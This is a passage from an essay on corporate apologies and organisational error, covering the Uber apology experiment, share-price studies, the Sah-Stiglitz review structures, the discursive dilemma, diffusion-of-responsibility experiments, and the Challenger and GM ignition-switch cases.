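The largest test of apologies by a company took place at Uber in 2017. Halperin and colleagues followed 1.5 million riders in six of its largest American markets after a late trip. A trip counted as late if it was among the latest 5% in its city, which usually meant 10 to 15 minutes behind the app's first estimate. Uber had divided the riders into eight closely matched groups. An hour after the trip, seven groups received an email and the eighth received nothing. Four of the groups, including one that received no apology, got a $5 coupon for a future trip. There were three versions of the apology. One was basic and began "Oh no!", one admitted that Uber knew its estimate was off, and one promised that Uber was working hard to give reliable arrival times. The researchers tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

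They measured spending after subtracting any discounts, so a coupon raised the total only if it led to enough extra travel to pay for itself. The table compares each group with riders who received nothing:

| What the rider received | Change in spending after 7 days | Change in spending after 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Admission | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Promise | −0.2% | −1.4% |
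| Coupon, no apology | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Only four of these fourteen figures are statistically different from zero, and all four are for riders who got a coupon. When the researchers pooled the groups, the benefit of a coupon was still visible after 84 days, while an apology without one had slightly reduced spending by then.

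The coupon recovered only part of the lost spending. In a separate analysis, Halperin and colleagues compared riders who had a very late trip with similar riders who took the same trip on time, and estimated that those with the late trip went on to spend 5–10% less. The coupon's 1.5% gain would recover between a seventh and a third of that. Only about 30% of riders opened the email, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger. But the subject line mentioned the $5, so riders could learn about the coupon without opening the email.

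The coupon worked about as well without an apology, so riders may simply have liked the discount. To test this, the researchers looked at another group of riders, to whom Uber had sent $5 coupons at random times. Those coupons were much less effective, by about 8% of net spending in the first week. But riders could use the random coupon several times within a week, and each use took another $5 off their net spending, which weakens the comparison. Better support comes from an experiment that Via, a shared-ride company, ran at about the same time. There too, a $5 coupon after a bad ride raised spending, while a coupon at a random time did not, and an apology without a coupon had no significant effect. The two studies disagree about which failures matter. At Via, the benefit came after late pickups but not after late arrivals, the only kind of failure Uber tested. Late arrivals may matter less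 at Via because people who share rides expect detours.

Some riders had a second or third late trip in the following weeks, and each time Uber sent half of them another apology. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending by about 2%, but the second made no difference. After a third late trip, riders who received a third apology and coupon spent less over the next week than those who had received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues' explanation is that customers treat an apology as a promise. Another possible explanation is irritation, since each email reminded riders of the previous ones. The results for the promise emails fit the first explanation better, but the differences between the wordings were small.

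The theory also predicted that apologies would work best on new customers, who are least sure what the company is like. Among riders who received an apology and a coupon, the newest seemed to respond most, but among those who received only an apology, the newest responded least. The estimates were too uncertain to confirm or refute the prediction. Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber, although their contract gave nobody the right to review the paper before they released it.

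Abeler and colleagues asked dissatisfied customers of an online auction seller to withdraw a bad rating. Customers who received only an apology agreed more often than those offered money. Halperin and colleagues suggest two reasons why this result differs from the one at Uber. Changing a rating costs a customer almost nothing, while a rider who returns to Uber has to spend money. Money offered in return for a better rating can also look like a bribe, whereas Uber's coupon came with no conditions. If they are right, an apology can improve what people say about a company without bringing them back as customers.

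Because Uber assigned the emails by group, the riders who got a coupon had not received better service than those who got nothing, and had no reason to expect better service later. The $5 was not evidence that Uber was more careful than other companies, even if some riders took it that way. The experiment is good evidence about what wins customers back, but it doesn't show whether they were right to return.

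### Mistakes, misdeeds and share prices

Outside the laboratory, apologies also seem to work better after mistakes than after misdeeds. In ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021), the management scholar Jonathan Bundy described his research with Farhan Iqbal and Michael Pfarrer on 241 unintentional accounting errors and 74 cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined a company $50,000 or more. They treated the errors as failures of capability and the EPA cases as failures of character. They measured each company's press coverage in the seven days after it responded, using software to classify articles from the 50 largest American newspapers.

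An apology helped only when people doubted the company's ability. Bundy thinks this is because someone who apologises for a mistake seems to be taking charge of it, while someone who apologises for cheating has admitted to being a cheat. Fischbacher and Utikal found something similar in their game. This difference tempts companies to describe misdeeds as mistakes. Anthropic admitted only a misjudgment in its June apology, but those who called the hidden limit sabotage thought it showed a fault of character. Bundy's results suggest that an apology would do less to win them over.

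Bundy doubts that denial is a good strategy in the long run, because seven days of newspaper coverage cannot show what happens later. He cites Nike, which at first blamed its suppliers for sweatshop labour, later accepted more responsibility and now has a good reputation on the issue. BP, by contrast, kept deflecting blame, and he thinks its reputation has suffered as a result. Two well-known cases are weak evidence, but both companies' reputations changed over years, and most studies of apologies end within weeks.

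Share prices are another way to measure the reaction. Economists estimate how a company's shares would have moved if nothing unusual had happened, and call the difference between the actual and estimated movements an abnormal return. For example, if a company's shares usually match the market but fall by 2% while the market rises by 1%, their abnormal return is −3%.

In 223 non-financial crises between 1983 and 2013, companies that were directly responsible lost less shareholder value over the 2 to 20 days after the event if they apologised, while those that were not directly responsible lost less if they didn't. *Sorry Doesn't Cut It, or Does It?* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2023) found no significant share-price reaction on average to apologies after major chemical disasters between 1985 and 2017. But companies consistently gained value when they shifted the blame, and tended to lose value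 in the longer term when they admitted mistakes. Shares also did worse when the press covered the disaster heavily, and better when it covered the apology heavily.

Both sets of results show that an apology has no fixed effect, but they differ on companies that admit fault. Timing may explain part of the difference. Investors may welcome an admission in the first few weeks because it calms regulators and the press, then regret it as the lawsuits arrive. Chemical spills can keep a company in court for years, so the longer period matters more for them than for many other crises. Also, some companies that blame others are telling the truth, and their shares may rise because investors learn that someone else will have to pay.

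Neither result comes from an experiment, because the companies chose whether to apologise. A company whose lawyers expect it to lose in court whatever it says has little reason not to admit its mistake, while one with a strong defence may stay silent. The first company's shares will probably do worse, but because of its weak case rather than its apology. Statistical corrections can reduce this problem only as far as researchers can find out what the companies knew.

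If admitting a mistake does lower a company's share price, that is a problem for the profit view, though its defenders can reply that silence would have cost the company even more. A falling share price can also encourage outsiders judging the company, because it may mean that investors expect the admission to be expensive, and careless companies are less likely to make expensive admissions.

### What companies did after breaking the law

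Researchers can check whether companies that break the law offend again, because violations are recorded. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues (2024) classified 21,932 press releases by hand and compared what companies announced before and after serious violations with what happened later. An earlier version, *Remedial Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, used 10,270 press releases and 461 major violations between 2000 and 2020. The violations included breaches of environmental law and consumer safety rules, and labour offences such as wage theft, unsafe workplaces and discrimination.

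After their violations became public, companies announced more measures that could improve their reputation, but these typically did not benefit the people the companies had harmed. Companies aimed the measures at consumers after every type of violation, and also at employees and shareholders after environmental ones. According to the earlier version of the study, companies that had broken environmental law became less likely to announce environmental measures and more likely to buy back their own shares. Share prices rose after measures aimed at shareholders and customers but not after those aimed at anyone else, so a company that cared only about its share price would have had little reason to help people living near a polluted river.

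The earlier version also found that, after an environmental violation, companies that took direct environmental measures later committed fewer environmental violations, while those that took measures for investors, customers or employees did not. The pattern was less clear after labour and consumer violations, where indirect measures, especially those aimed at consumers, seemed to be associated with a larger fall in later violations. One possible reason is that this group includes breaches of consumer safety rules, for which a measure aimed at consumers may be close to a direct repair.

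These findings are correlations, so they can help predict which companies will offend again, but they don't show what would prevent it. Suppose 100 companies have polluted rivers and 20 of them install better filters. In the next five years, 4 of those 20 pollute again, compared with 32 of the other 80. The filters may have halved the rate of repeat offences, from 40% to 20%, or the 20 companies may have been run by more careful people who would have offended less anyway. A regulator deciding whether to make every company install filters needs to know which explanation is right, but a neighbour who only wants to know which companies are more likely to pollute again can use the correlation either way.

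The press releases are also imperfect evidence, because a company may announce a measure and never complete it, or fix a fault without announcing it. Recorded violations may also fall because inspectors caught fewer of them. Cai and colleagues still take their evidence on later penalties as a sign that at least some of the measures were genuine attempts to improve. Because the research covers what companies did and not whether they apologised, it can't show whether companies that apologise offend less often than companies that stay silent after similar violations.

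Research on other kinds of failure has found similar attempts to please several audiences at once. In *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014) compared 94 companies that had to correct serious errors in their published accounts with matched companies that had made no such correction. They counted 1,765 attempts to repair a reputation across both groups. After the corrections, the companies with faulty accounts made more of these attempts than the matched companies, and their shares gained more from them. Efforts directed at investors and at other groups were both associated with more credible financial reporting. But credibility depends partly on whether investors believe the accounts, and they may believe accounts that still contain errors.

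Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, examined companies that had suffered data breaches and a broader set of companies in the news for bad social or environmental conduct. They reported in a working paper that, after a breach, companies gave more to charity and to politicians, paid their employees more and invested more in information technology. Only the spending on technology could directly protect customers' data, so it is a better guide than the donations to whether that data is safer.

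American environmental law sometimes lets offenders pay a smaller penalty if they also carry out an environmental project. Companies with worse records, and those under more pressure from environmentally minded shareholders, are more likely to choose the project. Choosing it is therefore not a reliable sign of a careful company. It may even suggest a less careful one, because companies with bad records have more to repair and the reduction in the penalty offsets part of the project's cost.

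*Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) examined physical changes at American power plants that the EPA had found in breach of its rules. The plants generated less electricity, burned less coal, used better fuel, and installed scrubbers, which remove pollutants from exhaust gases. They also invested in more efficient generators, sometimes with government subsidies. Changes like these are harder to fake than a statement of regret, and a scrubber keeps working after press coverage ends, as long as someone pays to run it.

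But the plants often passed the costs on to local communities through higher electricity prices, and according to the 2026 version of the paper, the burden may fall disproportionately on vulnerable people. The cleaner air is an improvement whoever pays for it, but if customers pay for the scrubbers, outsiders learn little from the installation about how much the company itself would give up to put things right.

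## How rules for combining decisions produce company errors

A company can repair the damage it caused and still make decisions the same way. Large companies seldom leave an important decision to one person. An engineer, a lawyer and a vice president may each have to approve a product in turn, or a committee may vote on it. Changing the rule for combining their opinions can change what the company does, even if nobody becomes wiser or more careful, so outsiders who see a bad decision can easily misjudge the people behind it.

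### Every approval or any approval

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of choosing projects when all reviewers sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project, as when a manager passes promising proposals up to a boss who makes the final choice. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer's approval is enough, as when two product managers can each launch a product without asking the other.

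Suppose each of two reviewers approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The hierarchy accepts the project only if both approve, which has probability *p*². The polyarchy rejects it only if both reject it, which has probability (1 − *p*)². It therefore accepts the project with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to *p*(2 − *p*).

If each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the rules give these results:

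| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy: both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy: either of two can approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy reach different decisions only when the reviewers disagree. Among 100 proposals, half of them good, the two reviewers will disagree about 16 good ones and 21 bad ones. The hierarchy rejects all 37 and the polyarchy accepts them. Rejecting them is worthwhile if a bad project loses the company more than about three quarters of what a good one earns. If only 10 of the 100 proposals are bad, the reviewers will disagree about 29 good ones and 4 bad ones, and rejecting them is worthwhile only if a bad project loses more than about seven times what a good one earns.

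A hierarchy therefore suits decisions in which one bad approval does great harm, such as releasing a drug. A polyarchy suits cheap experiments in which one success pays for many failures. Sah (1991) recalls in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that almost every major office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for photocopying. If the whole industry had been one company in which every manager could veto a new product, photocopiers might have arrived much later.

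*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also by Sah and Stiglitz, extended the theory to committees, which can set a rule between these extremes. Sah explains that the best rule is the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting, given the evidence those approvals provide. If a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and two of three reviewers like those in the table approve it while the third rejects it, it has a 67% chance of being good. That is enough if a bad project loses about as much as a good one earns. If a bad project loses ten times as much, the committee needs a unanimous vote, which raises the chance to 95%.

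A company needs to be careful about which actions require several approvals. If its engineers need three signatures to warn customers about a faulty blood-pressure monitor, and each manager independently approves a necessary warning 80% of the time, only 51% of necessary warnings will go out. Requiring every manager to agree keeps bad products off the market, but it also keeps customers from hearing about the bad products that are sold. Similarly, a company where one executive can withdraw a policy will reverse its mistakes faster than one where five must agree, even if its managers don't care more.

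If any one of five product managers can change a company's app, and each independently approves 10% of harmful changes, the company will make 41% of the harmful changes that all five consider. Customers may conclude that careless people work there, even though each manager rejects nine out of ten harmful changes.

### A test on mutual funds

The theory leaves out office politics, persuasion and much else that happens when people decide together, so its predictions might not hold in a real organisation. Csaszar tested them in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012), using 609 mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Most organisations keep no record of the good projects they turned down. But mutual funds must disclose their holdings regularly, so Csaszar could compare the shares a fund bought with those it could have bought.

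Csaszar used descriptions by the research company Morningstar to sort the funds into 324 run by one manager, 233 run by several managers who had to agree, and 52 run by several managers who each bought shares independently. The funds made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar counted a purchase as a mistake if the share did worse over the next quarter than the average share the fund might have bought, and a share the fund didn't buy as a mistake if it did better. To allow for luck and for differences in the shares available, Csaszar compared each fund's mistakes with those of 100,000 randomly generated portfolios.

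All three of the theory's predictions held. Funds whose managers bought independently made an average of 26 purchases a quarter, against 16 where the managers had to agree. The first group missed fewer good shares but bought more bad ones. Single-manager funds fell between the two on both kinds of mistake, though the differences were too small to rule out chance.

The structure of a fund explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of mistake, but share prices are so unpredictable that finding any effect is surprising. Nobody assigned the funds their structures at random, and managers who like taking chances may prefer to work independently. If that fully explained the result, their mistakes in selling shares should have differed too, but Csaszar found no such difference. Fund managers said that they thought hard about what to buy but often sold shares semi-automatically, for instance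 when the price fell to a set level, which would leave few opinions for a rule to combine. Another weakness is that Csaszar assumed managers had to agree whenever Morningstar named several without explaining how they worked together.

None of the structures was better overall, because missing a good share costs a fund as much as buying an equally bad one, and the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes later research by Patel, Sarkissian and Xia in which egalitarian teams earned higher returns than hierarchical ones. The two studies are hard to compare because a team of equals might require everyone to agree or let each member buy independently.

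### How people adjust to the rule

The formulas assume that reviewers judge a project the same way whatever the rule is. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson worried that it was turning down too many promising start-ups, so it changed its rule to let one partner's vote approve an investment. According to Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, the partners then became much less inclined to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted.

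Piezunka and Schilke tested this in a series of experiments. In the first, 140 business students in teams of about five voted individually on whether to invest in each of nine start-ups. Students voted for an average of 2.9 start-ups when one yes vote was enough for the team to invest, and 3.9 when the team needed two. In a later experiment with people from an online seminar, the average rose from 3.7 to 4.2 to 4.7 as the required votes increased from one to two to three.

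In a rough calculation that treats the students' votes as independent and every start-up as equally attractive, a team of five that needed one vote would invest in 85% of the start-ups. Requiring two votes would cut that to 51% if nobody changed how they voted, but because people became more willing to vote yes, it would fall only to 72%.

Voters have a good reason to adjust to the voting rule, because a vote matters only if it decides the outcome. When one yes is enough, your yes decides the outcome only if everyone else has said no, in which case you are probably wrong. When the vote must be unanimous, your yes matters only if all the others have approved, so the project is probably good. In one of the experiments, Piezunka and Schilke asked some participants to write about being the only person to vote yes, and those participants then supported fewer start-ups.

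Reviewers in a company can reason in the same way. With the figures from the table and equal numbers of good and bad proposals, 73% of the projects that reach the second reviewer in a hierarchy are good. In a polyarchy, only 22% of the projects that the first reviewer rejects are good, so a second reviewer who receives them should be stricter.

After a scandal, companies often promise an extra layer of review. This will probably help less than the formula predicts, even if sharing a decision doesn't make people feel less responsible. If two reviewers each relax until they approve 45% of bad projects instead of 30%, the hierarchy will accept 20% instead of 9%. That is still better than the 30% one strict reviewer would accept. Discussion may help too, since in another of the experiments the rule had less effect on people who talked before voting.

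### When two signatures are worth one

The hierarchy in the table accepts only 9% of bad projects because a second reviewer catches most of the first one's mistakes. This stops working if both of them make the same mistakes. Suppose the second reviewer simply copies the first on a share *s* of projects and judges the rest independently. The hierarchy then accepts a project with probability

*p*² + *s* × *p*(1 − *p*).

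For bad projects, with *p* at 30%, this gives 9% if the second reviewer never copies, 19.5% if they copy half the time and 30% if they always do, which is no better than having one reviewer. Copying also affects the polyarchy, because a good project that the first reviewer wrongly rejects no longer gets a real second chance.

Reviewers can make the same mistake without deliberately copying each other, because they may all rely on the same test report. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of approving a bad project, all five will approve it about once in 400 times if they judge independently, but 30% of the time if they read the same report and would draw the same conclusion from it. A company that defends a decision by saying that five teams reviewed it gives outsiders little reassurance unless some of those teams had their own evidence.

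Reviewers may also defer to one another. The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. The experts used to vote one after another, but the agency worried that they were following earlier votes and had them all vote at once. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often experts had followed earlier votes. They estimated that about half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that experts did so in 9% of the votes under the old system. An earlier version of the research, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), drew on more than ten thousand votes.

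Following other experts can be sensible, because someone who finds that six colleagues disagree may well have missed something. But anyone who counts the votes afterwards will overestimate the evidence, since ten votes in favour may represent three people's opinions of the drug and seven people's opinions of those three. Sah warns that communication can lead to a "mutual contamination of information".

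Reviewers who fear the same boss can end up agreeing even if they never speak to one another. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises a 1993 economic model in which a boss pays an employee to estimate something, such as the best value for a design feature. The boss will never learn the true answer, so can judge the employee's estimate only by comparing it with a rougher one of their own. The employee therefore has a reason to report something close to what the boss already thinks, and so would each of five reviewers working for that boss.

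This can make a hierarchy worse than a single independent reviewer. Suppose the boss is known to want half of the bad projects, and neither reviewer will object to those. The company will accept all of those and 9% of the rest, which is about 55% of bad projects, compared with 30% for a single independent reviewer.

The remedy depends on the cause. Voting at the same time prevents people from following earlier votes, but it doesn't correct a flawed report that everyone has read. Giving one reviewer the raw test data would help with the report, unless the reviewer is afraid to say what the data show. Reviewers are freer to object when the boss does not control their pay and promotion. From outside, companies with any of these problems appear to have the same safeguard, because each can show two signatures.

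### A majority for every reason and against the conclusion

Votes can produce a decision that makes no sense even when every voter is reasonable. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a heater with a wiring flaw. Company policy is to delay the launch if the flaw is dangerous and a fix is feasible before winter, and otherwise to go ahead. The policy doesn't require them to cancel a dangerous heater that they can't fix, though perhaps it should.

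| Manager | Is the flaw dangerous? | Is a fix feasible? | Delay the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Petra | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three managers have applied the policy correctly to their own beliefs. But if the committee votes on each question separately, it will decide that the flaw is dangerous, that a fix is feasible and that the launch should go ahead.

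List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where a majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a different majority that the defendant's conduct breached it, though only one judge thinks the defendant is liable. List and Pettit give a more extreme example, in which the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each of three workers rejects a different reason for buying it: one doubts the danger, one doubts that the guard would work and one can't afford to give up the pay rise. Two of the three workers accept each reason, yet all three vote against the guard.

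If three managers each answered two questions independently, and were equally likely to say yes or no to each, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible patterns of answers, or about 9%. Nobody knows how common it is in real companies, where managers' answers depend on the evidence and on one another.

The heater committee could avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether to delay, in which case it would launch, or by voting only on the two reasons and applying the policy, in which case it would delay. It could also overrule the majority on one of the reasons. List and Pettit prove that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee a consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent views the members may have, gives each member equal influence and treats every question in the same way.

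Nina was the only person in the room who believed both that the heater was dangerous and that the company could fix it, and she voted to delay. But if the heater later starts a fire, a journalist who reads the minutes will conclude that the company knew both things and launched it anyway.

An apology may be just as misleading. If the press office writes "We believed the heater was safe", it is describing Petra's view, while "We believed no fix was possible in time" describes Omar's. Two of the three managers disagreed with each sentence, although the writer may have honestly reported what one manager said. Anthropic gave several reasons for having hidden the Fable 5 safeguard, but outsiders do not know whether the people who approved it all accepted those reasons or each had a different one in mind.

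This doesn't excuse the managers. Either Omar or Petra could have delayed the launch by voting the other way. By Thompson's standard, each is answerable for their own mistake. Petra is to blame if she ignored test results that showed the danger, and Omar if he never asked the engineers about a fix. The chair may share the blame, because choosing what the committee would vote on also settled whether the launch went ahead. A chair who already knew the three managers' opinions would have come close to making the decision alone. Anyone who read the contradictory minutes before the launch could have asked the committee to reconsider.

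An investigator can work this out only if the company kept each manager's answer to each question. A record of the final vote would show that Nina objected, but not why Omar and Petra didn't. Records made before the fire are also better evidence than the managers' later memories, because after the fire Omar and Petra will both have reason to claim whichever belief looks most innocent.

The votes can take place months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. A company's promises can conflict in the same way. Suppose two of its three directors vote in January to publish a safety report with every new product, and a different pair vote in June to release the next product in September. If the report can't be ready by then, the company has to break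 one of these promises. The director who supported only the report will want to wait and the one who supported only the date will want to release, so the director who supported both will decide. If that director chooses the date, customers will see the company go back on its word, although only one director voted for the safety promise and then against keeping it.

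## How responsibility thins out inside an organisation

Working in a group changes what people are willing to do. An employee who would refuse to release a dangerous product on their own authority may sign one of the dozen forms needed to release it. Economists have reproduced some of this effect in laboratory games, where they can change one condition at a time, but the players are mostly students playing for small sums. Investigators have reconstructed it after disasters in large organisations, but they cannot rerun events to see which condition mattered.

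### When one refusal changes nothing

A person is pivotal when their single choice decides the group's outcome. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they think they are not pivotal. In one version of their experiment, 124 people, mostly students, each chose between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse, after watching a video of mice dying in gas. 46% took the money. In the other version, 128 people decided in groups of eight, all at the same time. Each could take €10, but if even one member did so, eight mice would die. This time 58.6% took the money, and every mouse in every group died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as participants learned afterwards.)

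Most of the extra deaths came from the group's decision rule. Even if people in groups had been only as willing to kill as people deciding alone, a group of eight would have saved its mice less than 1% of the time. Deciding in a group also raised the share of people willing to kill from 46% to 58.6%.

A participant who feels the death of eight mice as a €30 loss would turn down €10 if deciding alone. In a group, refusing helps only if the other seven also refuse. If the participant thinks there is a 20% chance of that, refusing is worth only €6 on average, so they take the €10. The results fit this reasoning, because the participants who thought their refusal least likely to matter were the most likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 9% of them would have killed eight mice if deciding alone.

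People may invent reasons to think their choice doesn't matter. Falk and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, where participants chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Participants and outsiders with nothing at stake gave similar estimates of the chance that one person's choice would decide the outcome. The main result was similar to that of the first experiment, with 39.7% of people keeping the money when deciding alone and 58.3% in groups.

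When group members played again after learning what had happened in their group, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone. Group members had greatly overestimated their influence at first, and they became more selfish as they learned how little they had. Long-serving employees who have watched several objections fail may also conclude that they have little influence. In another version, the members chose one after another, and about 95% of those who could see that somebody had already destroyed the donation took the money.

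A minority behaved differently. Among people who were certain that their refusal would be useless, about 18% refused anyway.

The participants could not talk to one another, and one person's consent was enough to cause the harm. In a company where every reviewer must approve a product, a single refusal would stop it, so "someone else would have done it" is a weaker excuse. The experiment shows only that the excuse influences people, so it does not refute Thompson's argument against accepting it. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron as its finance chief. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him.

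### Handing over the decision

People can also distance themselves from harm by letting someone else choose it. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) ran experiments in which people repeatedly shared money with a stranger, either directly or through an agent they hired. The strangers received much less when agents decided, often almost nothing, and nobody had to order an agent to be mean. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) summarise the explanation as a spreading of responsibility, in which the person who hires the agent feels less responsible and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

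Bartling and Fischbacher wanted to know whom the victims would blame. In their game, four players share 20 points. The first player can choose a fair split, with 5 points each, or an unfair one, which gives 9 points each to the first two players and 1 each to the others. The first player can also pass the choice to the second, who gains just as much from the unfair split. One of the two remaining players can then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. The table shows how many points they took on average after an unfair split:

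| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player passed the choice on, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, when the first player could only be fair or pass the choice on | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The first player left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the choice to another player cut the first player's punishment by more than two thirds. Even leaving it to a die reduced the punishment, although a die could not share the blame. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% passed on the choice when they could be punished, against 17% when they could not. Passing it on also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

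When the same people played for ten rounds, the victims did not learn to punish the first player more, and first players handed the choice to the second player more often in the later rounds. The victims' leniency towards the first player was partly reasonable, because the second player was free to choose the fair split and sometimes did. Inside a company, the person who receives the task may have less freedom. If engineers can meet an executive's launch date only by skipping tests, the executive shares the blame by Thompson's standard, even if customers are angry mainly at the engineers.

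Some companies sell leaders a way to distance themselves from unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a consultancy that supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. It advertised that a temporary executive could make these decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leader would not face the resentment.

Delegating only the announcement of a decision may not shift the blame for it. In an experiment reported in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson sometimes told people about an unfair decision that someone else had made. When there was room for shifting blame, using a spokesperson led people to punish both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily. A chief executive who sends a press officer to apologise may therefore gain less protection than one who let somebody else make the decision.

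### Warnings on their way up

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised the space agency NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it, or that its engineers still objected.

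A warning can disappear without anyone deciding to suppress it. For example, an engineer reports that a joint may not seal in cold weather, although the data are limited. The engineer's manager discusses it, accepts a counterargument and reports that the team raised a concern and resolved it. The next manager up has forty such items to cover and reports that the rocket is ready. Each person has honestly summarised what they think the next one needs, but the doubt has been lost. A good summary leaves out what its writer considers settled, so managers higher up don't see when the writer is wrong about that.

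The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. This gap doesn't prove that information got lost on the way up, because some managers may have heard the engineers and preferred a figure that suited the programme.

A warning that passes between departments can also fail if the people who understand the danger lack the authority to stop the work and those with the authority have no reason to read about it. The company may then keep the warning on file for years without acting on it.

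### Exceptions that become the norm

NASA and Thiokol had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rings. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. After studying the records, she argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had followed the rules.

In Vaughan's account, the trouble began with the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when engineers found that gas had eroded a ring, which the designers had not expected. The engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup. They judged the risk acceptable and took that judgment through the formal reviews. Similar damage on a later flight was within what they had already accepted. When the damage was worse, they studied it, found a reason to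 think it tolerable and accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept, step by step, what its own rules once treated as a warning.

Nobody needed to break a rule knowingly, because reviewers approved each step. A proposal in 1981 to fly with the damage that NASA tolerated by 1985 would probably have met strong resistance, but nobody had to make that proposal. Schedule pressure also subtly shaped what people thought a sensible engineer would delay a launch for. On the evening before the launch, NASA's insistence on solid data made caution harder to defend, because the Thiokol engineers had only incomplete figures and gas had leaked past a ring on a warm day too.

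The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which encouraged the mistake because it seemed like strong evidence that the rings were safe. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without one.

The strongest evidence against Vaughan's reading is that some people still saw the damage as deviant. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a July 1985 memo that a failed joint could kill the crew, and he was among those who argued against the launch. The engineers also complained that NASA would normally have asked them to prove that a launch was safe, but on the evening before this one they had to prove it was unsafe. If they were right, the managers broke an unwritten rule, even if they kept all the written ones. Vaughan's account explains well why the managers felt comfortable, but it doesn't show that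 they were blameless, because people can follow a procedure and still be careless about what it has come to permit.

### General Motors: a switch that nobody owned

In the early 2000s Raymond DeGiorgio, an engineer at the American carmaker General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring could pull the key out of position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM used the switch in the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, and did not recall the cars until 2014.

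GM hired Anton Valukas, chairman of a law firm that already worked for it, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In his 2014 testimony to the US Senate (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*), he said that DeGiorgio alone approved a switch far below GM's own specification, and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013.

GM's engineers knew about the stalling. One manager in charge of the Cobalt's quality had experienced it himself, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, but he and others did not regard it as a safety problem. The engineers who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. If GM had recognised a safety defect, it would have had to recall the cars. Because the engineers thought the stalling was only an annoyance, they took it to committees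 that discussed whether a repair was worth the money.

One of those committees brought together engineers from across the vehicle. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that GM designed it that way so that members would notice when a problem in one system affected another. The members were therefore well placed to connect the switch with the airbags, but none of them did. In February 2005 GM told its dealers about the stalling and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings, but it did not write to the customers. The next month the engineers presented two "Best Solutions" to the committee, neither of which improved the switch.

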